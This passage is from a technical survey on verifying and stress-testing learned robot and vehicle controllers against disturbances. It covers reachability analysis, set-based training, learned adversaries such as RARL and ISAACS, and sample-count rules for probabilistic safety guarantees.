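| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

At 2.5 seconds, more than two thirds of the states that NNV left undecided were safe. The ratio grows with the horizon, as expected from the wrapping effect, because NNV enclosed its sets in a box at every step. Without the boxes, the ratio at one second fell to 2.04, but the number of sets grew too fast to compute longer horizons. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics card.

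The solution between grid points is approximate, so a strict proof would need a bound on that error too. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million points, and a quadrotor with twelve needs 10²⁴, far more than any computer can handle.

### How far the tools scale

Methods that propagate sets can handle many more state variables. Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for six coupled quadrotors, which together have 72 state variables, over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. A single quadrotor took 0.14 seconds. To judge how tight the sets were, they simulated 100,000 random starting states, which can underestimate the true reachable set but not overestimate it. In the position variables, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the simulated one. Only the starting positions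 and velocities were uncertain in this test, so the result may not carry over to a disturbance that acts at every step.

Other systems are harder to bound tightly. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand was 0.84 wide in one direction, compared with 0.48 in simulation. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts only reduced the width to 0.74. Longer runs are harder still. When Shen and Chou extended the runs of a quadrotor with a neural controller up to fivefold, the computed set became infinite in 42% of them. Splitting on the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced this to 24%.

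Network size is another limit. Nath and colleagues say that tools with hard guarantees can handle controllers with a few hundred neurons, while a planner based on a modern generative model often has millions. Statistical methods work on larger networks but give weaker guarantees. Nath and colleagues instead let the large planner propose a path and train a small network, with at most 100 neurons, to follow it. They then verify the small network on that path for all admissible disturbances and store the paths that pass. Their tests included a quadcopter with twelve state variables. The guarantee covers only the stored paths, not others the planner might propose.

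Wendl and colleagues note that no existing toolbox can verify the robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many researchers use to train controllers. For these robots, which include standard test systems such as Hopper, a tester can look for failures but can't yet prove that there are none.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

If a controller is hard for the tools to check, its designers can train a different one. Most robust training methods train the network on individual disturbed observations. Wendl and colleagues instead use a zonotope to enclose all observations within a distance ε of the true state, then pass it through the network to get a set that contains every possible action. Training then rewards good performance at the centre of that set and penalises the set's size.

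They compared set-based training with standard training and with training against three kinds of attack, on four small tasks including a pendulum and two quadrotors. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They measured each controller by the lowest reward that reachability analysis could guarantee. With set-based training, verification succeeded for observation errors up to nine times larger than with the other methods. Controllers trained against an attack did better than the standard one against that attack, but their guaranteed reward was no better.

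Verification also became faster. The table shows the time in seconds that four toolboxes needed for controllers trained on a navigation task.

| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 | 130 | failed | failed |
| Set-based | 2.0 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 1,903 |

Wendl and colleagues also used CORA for training, so CORA's speed-up of more than 200 times could partly reflect a controller fitted to that tool. The other three tools do not rely on zonotopes, and they also did better with the set-based controller. On the same task, the version of the method that penalises only the set of actions took about 1.9 times as long to train as the standard method, and the full version took about 5.3 times as long.

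Related methods gave similar results. The α,β-CROWN tutorial reports that a quadrotor controller trained with the verifier's own bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Shen and Chou found that penalising large reachable sets during training made the computed sets much tighter and tracking only slightly worse.

Penalising the set of actions can also make a controller too cautious. A network that always outputs zero has the smallest possible set of actions, but it would let the wind push the car out of its lane. The reward for good performance reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In Wendl and colleagues' test with a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the controller from the version that needs less computation withstood the largest observation errors. However, it flew more slowly and reached its goal later than the others, and its guaranteed reward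 was lower for small errors.

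## Can one learned adversary stand in for the whole set?

When a system is too complex to verify, as robots simulated in MuJoCo still are, testers usually train an adversary instead. They freeze the controller and let a second neural network choose the disturbance from within the admissible set. The network learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, in this case the damage it causes. When further training no longer increases the damage, the testers report it, for example as how often the robot fell.

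For a fixed controller, some single adversary does as much damage as the worst disturbance in the set. Training could in principle find that adversary, but nothing in the training process shows whether it has.

Let m(μ) be the smallest safety margin in a run against the adversary μ, and let m* be the smallest margin that any admissible disturbance can force. If μ stays within the set, then

m* ≤ m(μ).

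If m(μ) is negative, so is m*, and the simulated system can fail. If m(μ) is positive, m* may still be negative, because m(μ) is only an upper bound on m*. Training more adversaries can lower this bound, but proving safety requires a lower bound on m*, which training never gives.

Suppose that gusts on the car can reach 0.8 and that training stops at a mediocre adversary, a steady push of 0.7. After six steps the car is 2.58 from the middle of the lane, so the worst case is at least 2.58. That alone doesn't rule out a position beyond 4, but the zonotope calculation showed that the car can be at most 3.75 from the middle at this step. The worst case is therefore between 2.58 and 3.75, which is inside the lane. The true value is 2.95, so the range is as wide as it is both because the adversary is weak and because the zonotopes are loose.

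### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Learned adversaries became popular as a way to train controllers. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats the differences between a simulator and the real world as extra forces on the robot. For instance, higher friction than expected acts like a force against the direction of motion. The paper's method, RARL, alternates between training the controller against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against the frozen controller. On the one-legged Hopper, the adversary pushes on the foot.

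Pinto and colleagues measured robustness with the test described above, freezing each finished controller and training a new adversary against it. An adversary left over from joint training would probably be weaker, because it spent most of its training on earlier versions of the controller. The RARL controllers did better than controllers trained without an adversary, but they had already been trained against similar adversaries.

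Learned attacks can be subtle. When a cart balancing a pole was moving fast, the trained adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so that the pole would fall unless the cart went even faster. A push against the motion might seem the best attack, but the controller could respond to it by slowing down.

### A guarantee relative to a benchmark

Adversaries trained this way come with no guarantee about how close they are to the worst case. In *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020) prove a limited guarantee for a method that learns during a single run. The method needs a model of the system but treats the controller, which may be nonlinear or adapt over time, as a black box. At each step it observes the control action and the cost, then chooses the next disturbance.

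The guarantee concerns regret, a standard measure in online learning. Let J(A) be the total cost that the method A causes over T steps, and let Π be a class of simpler adversaries that serve as a benchmark. Then

regret = (largest J(π) for any π in Π) − J(A).

Each adversary in the benchmark class computes the disturbance from the last H control actions:

w(t) = M₁u(t−1) + M₂u(t−2) + … + M_H u(t−H).

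The matrices M₁, …, M_H stay fixed throughout the run, and their overall size is bounded. The class lets the wind depend on past steering because past actions carry information about the state. It can approximate any adversary that is a linear system driven by the state.

For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Ghai and colleagues prove that the expected regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so it roughly halves when the run is four times as long. The proof is difficult because the adversary has to maximise a quadratic function, which can have several local maxima. But an efficient algorithm can find the global maximum when the only constraint is a limit on the overall size of the matrices. At each step, the method adds a random term to keep its choice from changing too abruptly, then uses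 this algorithm to find the matrices that would have done the most damage so far.

An adversary with low regret may still do much less damage than the worst case, because an adversary outside the benchmark class may do much more. The comparison with the benchmark class also holds the control actions fixed, so J(π) is the cost that π would have caused if the controller had acted exactly as it did against A.

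In the car example, the benchmark exaggerates what a steady wind can do because it replays fixed actions. Under the alternating wind of strength 1, the car keeps returning to the middle, and the controller's first five actions add up to only −0.26. If we replay those actions against a steady wind of 1, the car is at 4.74 after five steps, outside its lane. A controller that could react would steer harder, and the car would be at 3.36. For a controller that overreacts to disturbances, the benchmark could understate the steady wind's effect.

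Ghai and colleagues compared the method with five other ways of generating disturbances, all but one of which had to use disturbances of the same fixed size. The strongest competitor on most tests was the H∞ generator, a classical game theory solution that is computed in advance and assumes that the controller also plays optimally. On 11 random linear systems, the new method did the most damage to two of three controllers. Against the third, which does play optimally in the H∞ sense, it did 99.7% as much damage as the H∞ generator, which is theoretically the best possible against that controller. Disturbances in random directions did about a third as much damage as the new method to the first two controllers.

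The other experiment used a drone in the simulator AirSim. The state had 13 components, and the adversary could change the wind every quarter of a second. Strong updraughts and downdraughts were the best attack. The H∞ generator and the new method were both effective against AirSim's own controller. The widely used PX4 autopilot adapted to the vertical wind, which made the H∞ generator much less effective, but the new method adapted in turn and stayed effective. A tester who had relied on the H∞ generator, which is computed in advance, would have overrated PX4. The regret theorem does not cover this experiment, because a drone's dynamics are nonlinear and the method used a linear model fitted around hovering flight.

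### Falls that random pushes missed

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The first was a simple learned controller that walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s in simulation. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. For comparison, they ran four standard tests with pushes in the same range:

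- a constant push of random strength;
- random pushes that changed every two seconds;
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds;
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

People were not much better than the standard tests at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. Against those three, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. It lasted 1.38 seconds against an adversary that could change its output only five times a second and could not observe the joints.

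The second target was a much more robust controller, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The adversary could give walking commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 N. It caused no falls when it used only one of these channels, but it did when it used any two. Testing each kind of disturbance separately would therefore have missed these failures. With false orientations and commands, the attack also worked on the real robot. Orientation errors of almost 3 degrees occur in practice, even on flat indoor ground. When Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality.

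The same study shows that a learned adversary can easily miss a failure, depending on its reward. In many experiments, the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's reward. With this choice, training ended without a fall. The adversary did find falls when its reward instead penalised it for every step the robot stayed up and gave it credit for tilting and shaking the body. The controller's reward depended mostly on how well the robot followed its commands, so a robot that kept walking badly kept collecting penalties. A fall would have ended those penalties, so the first adversary gained more by making the robot walk badly than by making it fall.

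Repairing one weakness can also leave another. Shi and colleagues trained a controller with pushes that came mostly from the front and back. A first adversary knocked the robot over by pushing it to one side. After they retrained the controller against that attack, a second adversary knocked the robot over by pushing it to the other side. Each time an adversary is trained, it tends to settle on one kind of attack, so an engineer who stops after the first repair may miss the second weakness.

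Shi and colleagues also retrained the competition controller against its adversary. A new adversary then found no falls, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. This is reasonable evidence of improvement, because the same method had found falls at 3 degrees before the retraining. It does not prove that the robot cannot fall, and they acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

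### An aircraft and a lunar lander

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller that steers a small simulated aircraft along a path. The disturbance changed six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments. Flight data provided limits on how large each change could be and how fast it could vary. To handle the rate limit, the adversary observed the current values of the changes, which makes them part of the state. Every run also included random wind and sensor noise.

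They compared random changes with changes chosen by a learned adversary, using 1,000 trials for each combination of controller and disturbance. They also tested a conventional controller. The table gives averages over the trials, in metres.

| Controller | Error | Random changes | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | mean along the path | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Learned | largest along the path | 6.50 | 8.02 |
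| Conventional | mean along the path | 4.98 | 5.96 |
| Conventional | largest along the path | 9.90 | 12.12 |

The adversary increased every error by 20 to 23%, a much smaller effect than in the walking robot test, but this test was also milder. To be fair to all the learned controllers, Marquis and colleagues used an adversary trained against a separate, conventional controller. This makes the controllers easier to compare, but an adversary trained against the learned controller itself might well have caused larger errors. The averages also don't show how bad the worst runs were. In a related comparison of controllers with less training, the average largest error of most groups was between 8 and 11 metres, but individual runs reached about 25 metres.

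Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, applied the idea to a simulated lunar lander. They trained the controller first without disturbances and then with random ones. They then froze it and trained an adversary that could push the lander, misalign its thrust and reduce its engine efficiency, all within the limits used in the random training. The adversary could change each disturbance only gradually, and its only reward was the lander's final distance from the landing pad.

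The landings became clearly less precise, although the controller had trained on disturbances of the same size and could observe their current values. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues attribute this to the order of the disturbances, since independent random draws rarely produce a long, coordinated sequence. Further training against the adversary made the controller better under strong disturbances but somewhat less precise under mild ones. The study is preliminary and models the lander as a point mass, which cannot tip over.

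### ISAACS: one disturbance or all of them

None of these experiments could measure how far the learned adversary was from the worst case, because nobody knew the worst case. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) chose a system small enough that they could compute the worst case. Their simulated race car has to stay on a straight road and avoid obstacles. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle, and a disturbance acts on the rate of change of each.

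ISAACS trains a controller whose only aim is safety, together with a disturbance whose only aim is to cause a failure. Both try to solve the equation

V(x) = max over u of min over w ∈ W of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, w)) },

where g(x) is the current safety margin and V(x) is the smallest margin in the future if both sides play as well as possible. This is the recursion from the car in the wind, except that the controller now chooses its action as well. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of an action and a disturbance in a given state. In training, Hsu and colleagues use a version of the equation that gives less weight to the distant future.

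Training updates the disturbance and the critic more often than the controller, so the disturbance can adjust to the current controller before the controller changes again. This matches the order of moves in the equation.

A controller that always trains against the newest disturbance may overfit to it and become vulnerable to older ones. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of the best controllers and disturbances from earlier in training. It draws the opponent for each training run from the stored disturbances, favoring those that have caused failures more often. Periodically, it adds the current controller and disturbance to the leaderboard, tests the new pairings, and drops the worst performers if there are too many.

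The finished controller serves as a fallback for another controller, which drives the car but gives less weight to safety. At every step, a safety filter checks whether the car would still be safe if it carried out the driving controller's proposed action and the fallback took over right afterwards. If so, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter uses the fallback.

One way to check the fallback plan is to simulate it against the learned disturbance. This gives a single future path, and the plan passes if that path avoids failure. The other way covers all admissible disturbances. The filter first simulates the plan with no disturbance, then computes a feedback rule that steers the car back towards this path whenever it drifts away. The possible deviations from the path form a set E(k), which grows according to

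E(k+1) = A_k E(k) ⊕ B_k W ⊕ L_k.

The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The matrix A_k describes how an existing deviation develops under the feedback rule, and B_k describes the effect of a new disturbance. L_k accounts for the error from using a linear model. The plan passes if the car's body would not touch an obstacle or the edge of the road at any position in these sets, and if the feedback rule never requires more steering or acceleration than the car can produce.

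Hsu and colleagues trust the learned controller in this check but not the learned disturbance. A poor controller makes the filter reject more plans than necessary, whereas a poor disturbance may make it accept a plan that would lead to a crash under a different disturbance.

### How often each check fails

To find the true worst case, they solved the equation on a grid of about 91 million points, then ran the filters against the worst disturbance from that solution. In each of the 395 starting states, the driving controller alone would have failed, but the learned fallback could keep the car safe. The table also includes a simpler filter that relies on the critic's estimate instead of simulating the plan.

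| Check | Safe runs | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate is positive | 94% | none |
| Critic's estimate is above 0.05 | 100% | none |
| Simulation against the learned disturbance | 99% | none |
| All admissible disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% | 51 steps, renewed whenever a new plan passes |

The simulation against the learned disturbance was close to the grid solution in both safety and number of interventions. The full-set check intervened more often than the simulation did. The critic with the raised threshold intervened about as often as the full-set check and was just as safe in these runs, but an engineer has to find the right threshold by trial and error, which is hard to do before the car is in use.

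In this experiment, covering the whole set prevented failures in about 1% of runs but led to more interventions. The learned disturbance did worse in a state-by-state comparison. Simulation with it wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states where the true worst disturbance defeats the learned controller. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the filter repeats its check at every step and the test runs began only in states where the fallback could succeed. The 12% would be the relevant figure for a tester who used the learned disturbance to map the states in which the controller is safe.

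The theorem's guarantee for the full set requires L_k to contain the whole error of the linear model. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error by widening the disturbance bounds by 5%. The perfect safety record suggests that this was enough, but they did not prove it.

The 12% figure is known only because a system with five state variables can be solved on a grid. A tester cannot compute the corresponding figure for a walking robot with dozens of state variables.

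### Replacing the minimum with a network

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, apply a similar method to a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. In theory, their safety filter accepts an action u only if

min over w ∈ W of Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x)).

V(x) measures how safely the robot can still complete the task from state x. Q is the corresponding value after a particular action and disturbance, and β limits how much the value may fall in one step. Oh and colleagues prove that, if these values are exact, the filter keeps the task achievable against every admissible disturbance from almost every state where it can be achieved. The proof requires one technical condition on the boundary of the set of such states.

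Computing the minimum at every step would be too slow for the robot, so a neural network proposes one disturbance μ(x, u) and the filter evaluates Q only for that one. The result can never be lower than the minimum, so if the network misses the worst disturbance, the filter may accept an action that the exact condition would reject. The values of Q and V also come from neural networks and have their own errors. Oh and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not automatically extend to learned values and policies".

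Joint training fits the learned disturbance to the fallback controller, but the filter has to evaluate actions that the fallback would never take. A copy of the disturbance is therefore trained further on actions from many different controllers, in an attempt to make it more reliable.

The robot completed the task in 86.9% of 1,000 simulated jumps while this disturbance pushed its body with up to 30 N. With a filter trained only to avoid failure, the success rate was 0.7%, mostly because the robot never crossed the gap. The failed jumps do not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact values and a starting state from which success is possible. The successful jumps show that the robot can withstand the pushes this network chose, but another admissible push might still have made it fall. Oh and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as a way to get a probabilistic guarantee about the learned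 filter itself.

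## What do sampled tests say about a whole set?

Proofs that cover a whole admissible set need a model of the system, and a learned adversary can miss the worst disturbance. Testers who can run a robot or simulator but not inspect it can still draw disturbances at random from the set, run the system many times and count the failures. From that count they can learn something about the disturbances they never drew, though less than they would from a proof.

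### Safe against one policy or against a set

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, describe such a test by

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t); ω(t)).

The controller under test is part of f. The testing action u is whatever the tester controls, such as a push on a robot or the driving of the car ahead. It must come from a set U(s) that may depend on the state s. So u is a disturbance, and U(s) is the admissible set W(x) in another notation. The symbol ω stands for the remaining randomness that the tester doesn't control, such as road friction.

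Let Φ be a region of states that contains no failures, and let each run start at a random state in Φ and last a fixed number of steps. Φ is an ε-almost safe set against a testing policy π if a run in which π picks the disturbances leaves Φ with probability at most ε. It is an ε-almost controlled safe set on U(s) if the same holds when the tester samples the disturbances from all of U(s). "Controlled" can mislead because in control theory a controlled invariant set is usually one in which a well-chosen control can keep the state, but these disturbances aren't chosen to help.

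An earlier paper, *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021), proposed reporting such a region in addition to a failure rate, because the region also shows the states from which the system is likely to fail.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that N independent runs start in Φ and all of them stay there. Then Φ is ε-almost safe with confidence at least 1 − β if

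N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

To see why, suppose a run leaves Φ with probability greater than ε. The probability that N runs all stay inside is then less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most β under the rule. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 6.908/0.01005 = 687.3, so the tester needs 688 runs without a failure. The same calculation gives the 59 calibration runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

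Increasing the confidence requires far fewer extra runs than reducing ε. Reducing β from 0.001 to one in a million only doubles the number of runs, to 1,375, while reducing ε by the same factor of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,000. The formula doesn't include the number of state variables or the size of the neural network, so the rule works for a humanoid robot as well as for a pendulum. Control theorists had used such counts before. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived explicit minimum sample sizes much smaller than classical results required.

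### What the remaining one per cent can hide

The rule works for any yes-or-no outcome of a run, including whether the car in the wind leaves its lane. Suppose every run starts in the middle of the lane and lasts eight steps, with each gust drawn independently and uniformly from [−1, 1]. The car then leaves its lane in only about one run in 22 billion. A tester who makes 688 runs will almost certainly see no failure and will conclude, correctly, that at most 1% of runs fail. The same controller would fail verification because the constant push of 1 takes the car out of its lane. To lower the bound ε to the true failure probability, the tester would need about 150 billion runs.

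The sampled result holds for one stochastic adversary, a single selection of the set, so it gives a probability under that selection instead of a result for every disturbance. A different selection gives a different probability. If a fair coin sets the gust at each step to −1 or +1, all eight gusts point the same way in one run out of 128 on average. The failure probability is still below 1%, but 688 runs would now have a more than 99% chance of revealing a failure.

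In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu ask which distribution is reasonable when the engineer knows only that the parameters lie in a box, and judge the uniform distribution by two worst-case criteria. Such criteria can justify a choice of distribution, but the test result is still a probability.

### Mapping where a robot is safe

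Testers rarely know a suitable region Φ in advance. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, find one for walking robots by testing. Their algorithm starts with a grid of points that covers all the conditions of interest, such as walking speeds and pushes, and runs the robot from one point at a time. After a fall, it removes the states that led to the fall and samples nearby points next. If a safe run reaches a new state outside the region, the algorithm adds that state. It stops once enough runs in a row have started in the region and stayed there.

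The tests covered six controllers, four of them learned, in simulations of the robots Rabbit, Cassie and Digit. Mapping the safe region of one learned controller for Digit took 619 runs on average, each lasting at most ten seconds. The rule requires 342 of these runs for ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001.

Some results in the maps were unexpected. Under the same repeated push, Cassie survived at least 100 trials each when walking backwards at 0.2 m/s, stepping in place and walking forwards at 0.4 m/s, but fell in two of five trials when walking forwards at 0.2 m/s. It also survived 100 trials with a push of 40 N along its walking direction combined with 25 N from the left, but fell in five of ten when the 25 N came from the right. This sensitivity to the side of the push may come from a slight drift. One of Cassie's learned controllers drifted to the left at 0.2 m/s and to the right at 0.4 m/s, by less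 than 5 cm in ten seconds, and its more stable side changed as well.

A robot that behaves so differently at neighbouring speeds may also have weak spots between the grid points, where no run started. ε also applies only to a single run, so with ε = 0.02 and ten-second runs, the result would still allow a fall about every eight minutes.

Searching for a region also weakens the stated confidence. Each time the region changes, the count starts again, and the new region may pass by luck even if it is bad. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to a different method, which uses one confidence level at several stages. In the tests of Digit, an average of 116 runs ended in a fall or failed to start as intended, so the algorithm may well have tried around a hundred regions. If it tries 100, the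 upper bound on the probability of accepting a bad one rises from β = 0.1% to 100β = 10%. Dividing β by 100 would restore the original confidence but raise the final count from 342 to 570 runs.

### Does it help to try dangerous disturbances first?

Engineers often begin with the disturbances that look most dangerous, hoping to find failures sooner. According to an impossibility theorem in Weng and colleagues' paper on aggressiveness, this doesn't help on average if the system could be anything at all. The theorem compares two tests, T₁ and T₂, that cover the same states and disturbances and differ only in the order or the distribution in which they sample them. For any sequence g of m test results,

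Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂),

where both sums run over every possible system f. Iowa State University's *Bowen Weng*, a profile of the lead author, connects the result to the "no free lunch" theorems about search algorithms.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are three gusts to test, weak, medium and strong, and each either causes a failure or doesn't, which makes eight possible systems. Whichever gust the tester tries first, it causes a failure in four of the eight. If it causes no failure, four possible systems remain, and each of the other two gusts causes a failure in two of them. The first result gives no information about the other gusts, so no order is better than another. The proof extends this argument to any number of tests by induction.

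The weak point is the assumption that every system is equally likely. It treats a robot that falls under weak pushes but withstands strong ones as just as likely as a robot that does the opposite, and it implies that behaviour at one speed is unrelated to behaviour at nearby speeds. Real machines have mass and momentum, which rule out most of these systems. For the car, full-strength gusts find failures more than a hundred million times as often as uniformly sampled gusts.

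Weng and colleagues accept that completely unknown systems are rare, and that the theorem doesn't apply to their own vehicle tests as a whole, since a vehicle cannot accelerate arbitrarily. They point out that accelerated testing can work in practice without contradicting the theorem, because each success concerns a particular kind of system.

Even if all systems are equally likely, the theorem is exact only for one-step runs, because longer runs can share transitions. Suppose that each new transition leads to a failure with probability 10% and that a first run of two steps was safe. A second two-step run that starts with the same transition has only one new transition, so it fails with probability 10%. If both of its transitions were new, it would fail with probability 19%. Testing runs in an order that avoids repeated transitions therefore finds failures sooner, but the proof assumes that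 the results of different runs are unrelated. This gap does not justify preferring strong disturbances, since under the uniform assumption a strong push is still no more likely to cause a fall than a weak one.

Experiments with two learned controllers for Cassie show that the theorem has some practical relevance. One controller was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, and the other to pushes from a different range of directions. A test that starts with the worst pushes for one would be slow to find failures in the other. With the first controller, while slowing down at 0.2 m/s, Cassie also fell under a sideways push of 10 N but withstood one of 20 N.

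### Which of two tests is harder?

If a push of 10 N can do more harm than one of 20 N, force is a poor measure of how hard a test is. Weng and colleagues compare tests by the regions in which the system is safe. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the almost safe sets that the same system has under two tests. The first test is more aggressive if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂.

If a system is safe from a given state against the more aggressive test, it is also safe from that state against the less aggressive one, apart from the fraction ε. If neither region contains the other, neither test is more aggressive.

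The observed failure rate always ranks two tests, even when each finds failures that the other misses. Weng and colleagues show this with a simulated car that follows another vehicle on a three-lane road. The car either only adjusts its speed or can also change lanes. Five policies for the vehicle ahead served as tests:

- it drives steadily;
- it brakes to a stop;
- it waits in the next lane, cuts in and brakes;
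- it predicts the car's path and tries to get close to it;
- a neural network, trained to cause collisions, drives it.

The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a collision.

| Vehicle ahead | Car that changes lanes | Car that only adjusts speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Braking | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cutting in | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Predicting | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Neural network | 40.7% | 41.0% |

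The neural network is clearly the hardest test by failure rate. But for the car that changes lanes, 7% of the starting conditions that were tested were safe against the network but unsafe against the simpler policy that cuts in. In one of them, the other vehicle started 10 metres ahead in the next lane. When the network controlled that vehicle, it cut in and braked too early, and the car stopped in time. Under the simpler policy, it waited longer and caused a collision. A tester who had kept only the test with the highest failure rate would have missed this collision.

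The maps used a coarse grid, with steps of 5 metres and 5 m/s, so small differences between regions may partly be due to estimation error. But for both cars, the braking policy was clearly more aggressive than steady driving, and cutting in was clearly more aggressive than braking.

Mapping a safe region takes many runs, but a tester can often compare two tests with only one map. The tester maps the region for the first test and then runs the second test from states inside it. If enough runs in a row avoid failure and the states they visit outside the region have a small enough total probability, the first test is at least as aggressive as the second. In a comparison of two sets of pushes on Cassie with ε = 0.001, this check took 9,206 runs, compared with 18,482 for mapping the second region. The failure rates, 17% and 10%, gave the same ranking as the regions.

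Repeating the same test can also give a different failure rate. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated a published test for automated vehicles 100 times on one driving algorithm and got 100 different risk estimates. The test, which concentrates on dangerous situations to save time, took as many as almost 90,000 runs for that algorithm and at most about 4,000 for another.

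One proposal is to divide the possible estimates into intervals and report the middle of the interval that contains the result, so that repeated tests usually give the same number. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to tests that change their sampling as they go. Laboratories that agree in this way have measured the same failure probability, but they may all have missed the same rare disturbance.

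### Certificates for a single step

Weng and colleagues' rule applies to whole runs. Wu, Wagner and colleagues instead certify a single step of a system whose dynamics and disturbance distribution are both unknown. Their certificate is a function h that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside, and that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ h(x), with 0 < γ < 1,

for every state x in the safe set and every disturbance. If it holds everywhere, no disturbance can take the system out of the safe set. The simplest version of the method checks the condition only on N sampled pairs of a state and a disturbance. If it finds an h that satisfies all of them, then with confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states remain safe for one step with probability at least 1 − α₂. This requires

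N ≥ 2/(α₁α₂) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h.

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a system with two state variables needed 15,053 samples and one with seven needed 114,253. The formula does not include the number of state variables, but in these experiments m doubled with each added state variable.

Weng and colleagues' rule gives the same guarantee with far fewer samples. Setting all coefficients of h to zero makes h zero throughout the safe set, so every sampled step that stays in the set satisfies the condition. The method therefore accepts exactly when no sampled step leaves the safe set, and the tester only needs to count the steps that leave. If more than 5% of the states each had more than a 5% chance of leaving, more than 0.25% of all steps would leave. With ε = 0.0025 and β = 10⁻⁶, the rule requires 5,520 steps, regardless of the number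 of state variables.

In two of nine examples, the sampled certificate passed although a search for a worst-case certificate had failed. One of these examples has state variables x and y and a safe set that is a disc of radius 0.8. The disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at −0.7 and 0.7. No worst-case certificate can exist for this disc, because a disturbance of −0.7 takes the system from the edge point x = 0.8, y = 0 to just outside. But the system can leave only from a state very close to the edge, and only if the disturbance is at least about four standard deviations from the mean. Wu and colleagues simulated a billion steps, and the system never left the disc.

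They suggest reapplying the one-step guarantee at each step while the system is running. The guarantee weakens over many steps. For a controller that acts fifty times a second, a 95% probability per step guarantees only about 8% over a whole second. Even that holds only if every state along the way is among the 95% of states that the guarantee covers. A controller could steer the system from most states into the other 5% and fail there on the next step.

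### From one step to unlimited time

A tester who knows the dynamics and lacks only the distribution of the disturbance can get stronger guarantees. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use disturbance samples to bound the probability that a system stays safe for a given number of steps.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, extend this to unlimited time. They assume that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, which gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every disturbance in a known, closed and bounded set. Under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set.

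The lane contains such a set for gusts up to 0.8 but not for gusts up to 1. With gusts up to 1, some sequence of eight gusts takes the car out of the lane from any position in it, and the probability of such a sequence never falls below a fixed positive number. If the gusts are drawn uniformly at random, the car therefore eventually leaves the lane with probability one, even though an eight-step run from the middle fails only once in 22 billion runs.

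Wu and colleagues use this result to split the problem in two. They compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the disturbance set, without using the distribution. Then they use samples to find starting states from which the system is likely to reach that set within a limited time while staying safe.

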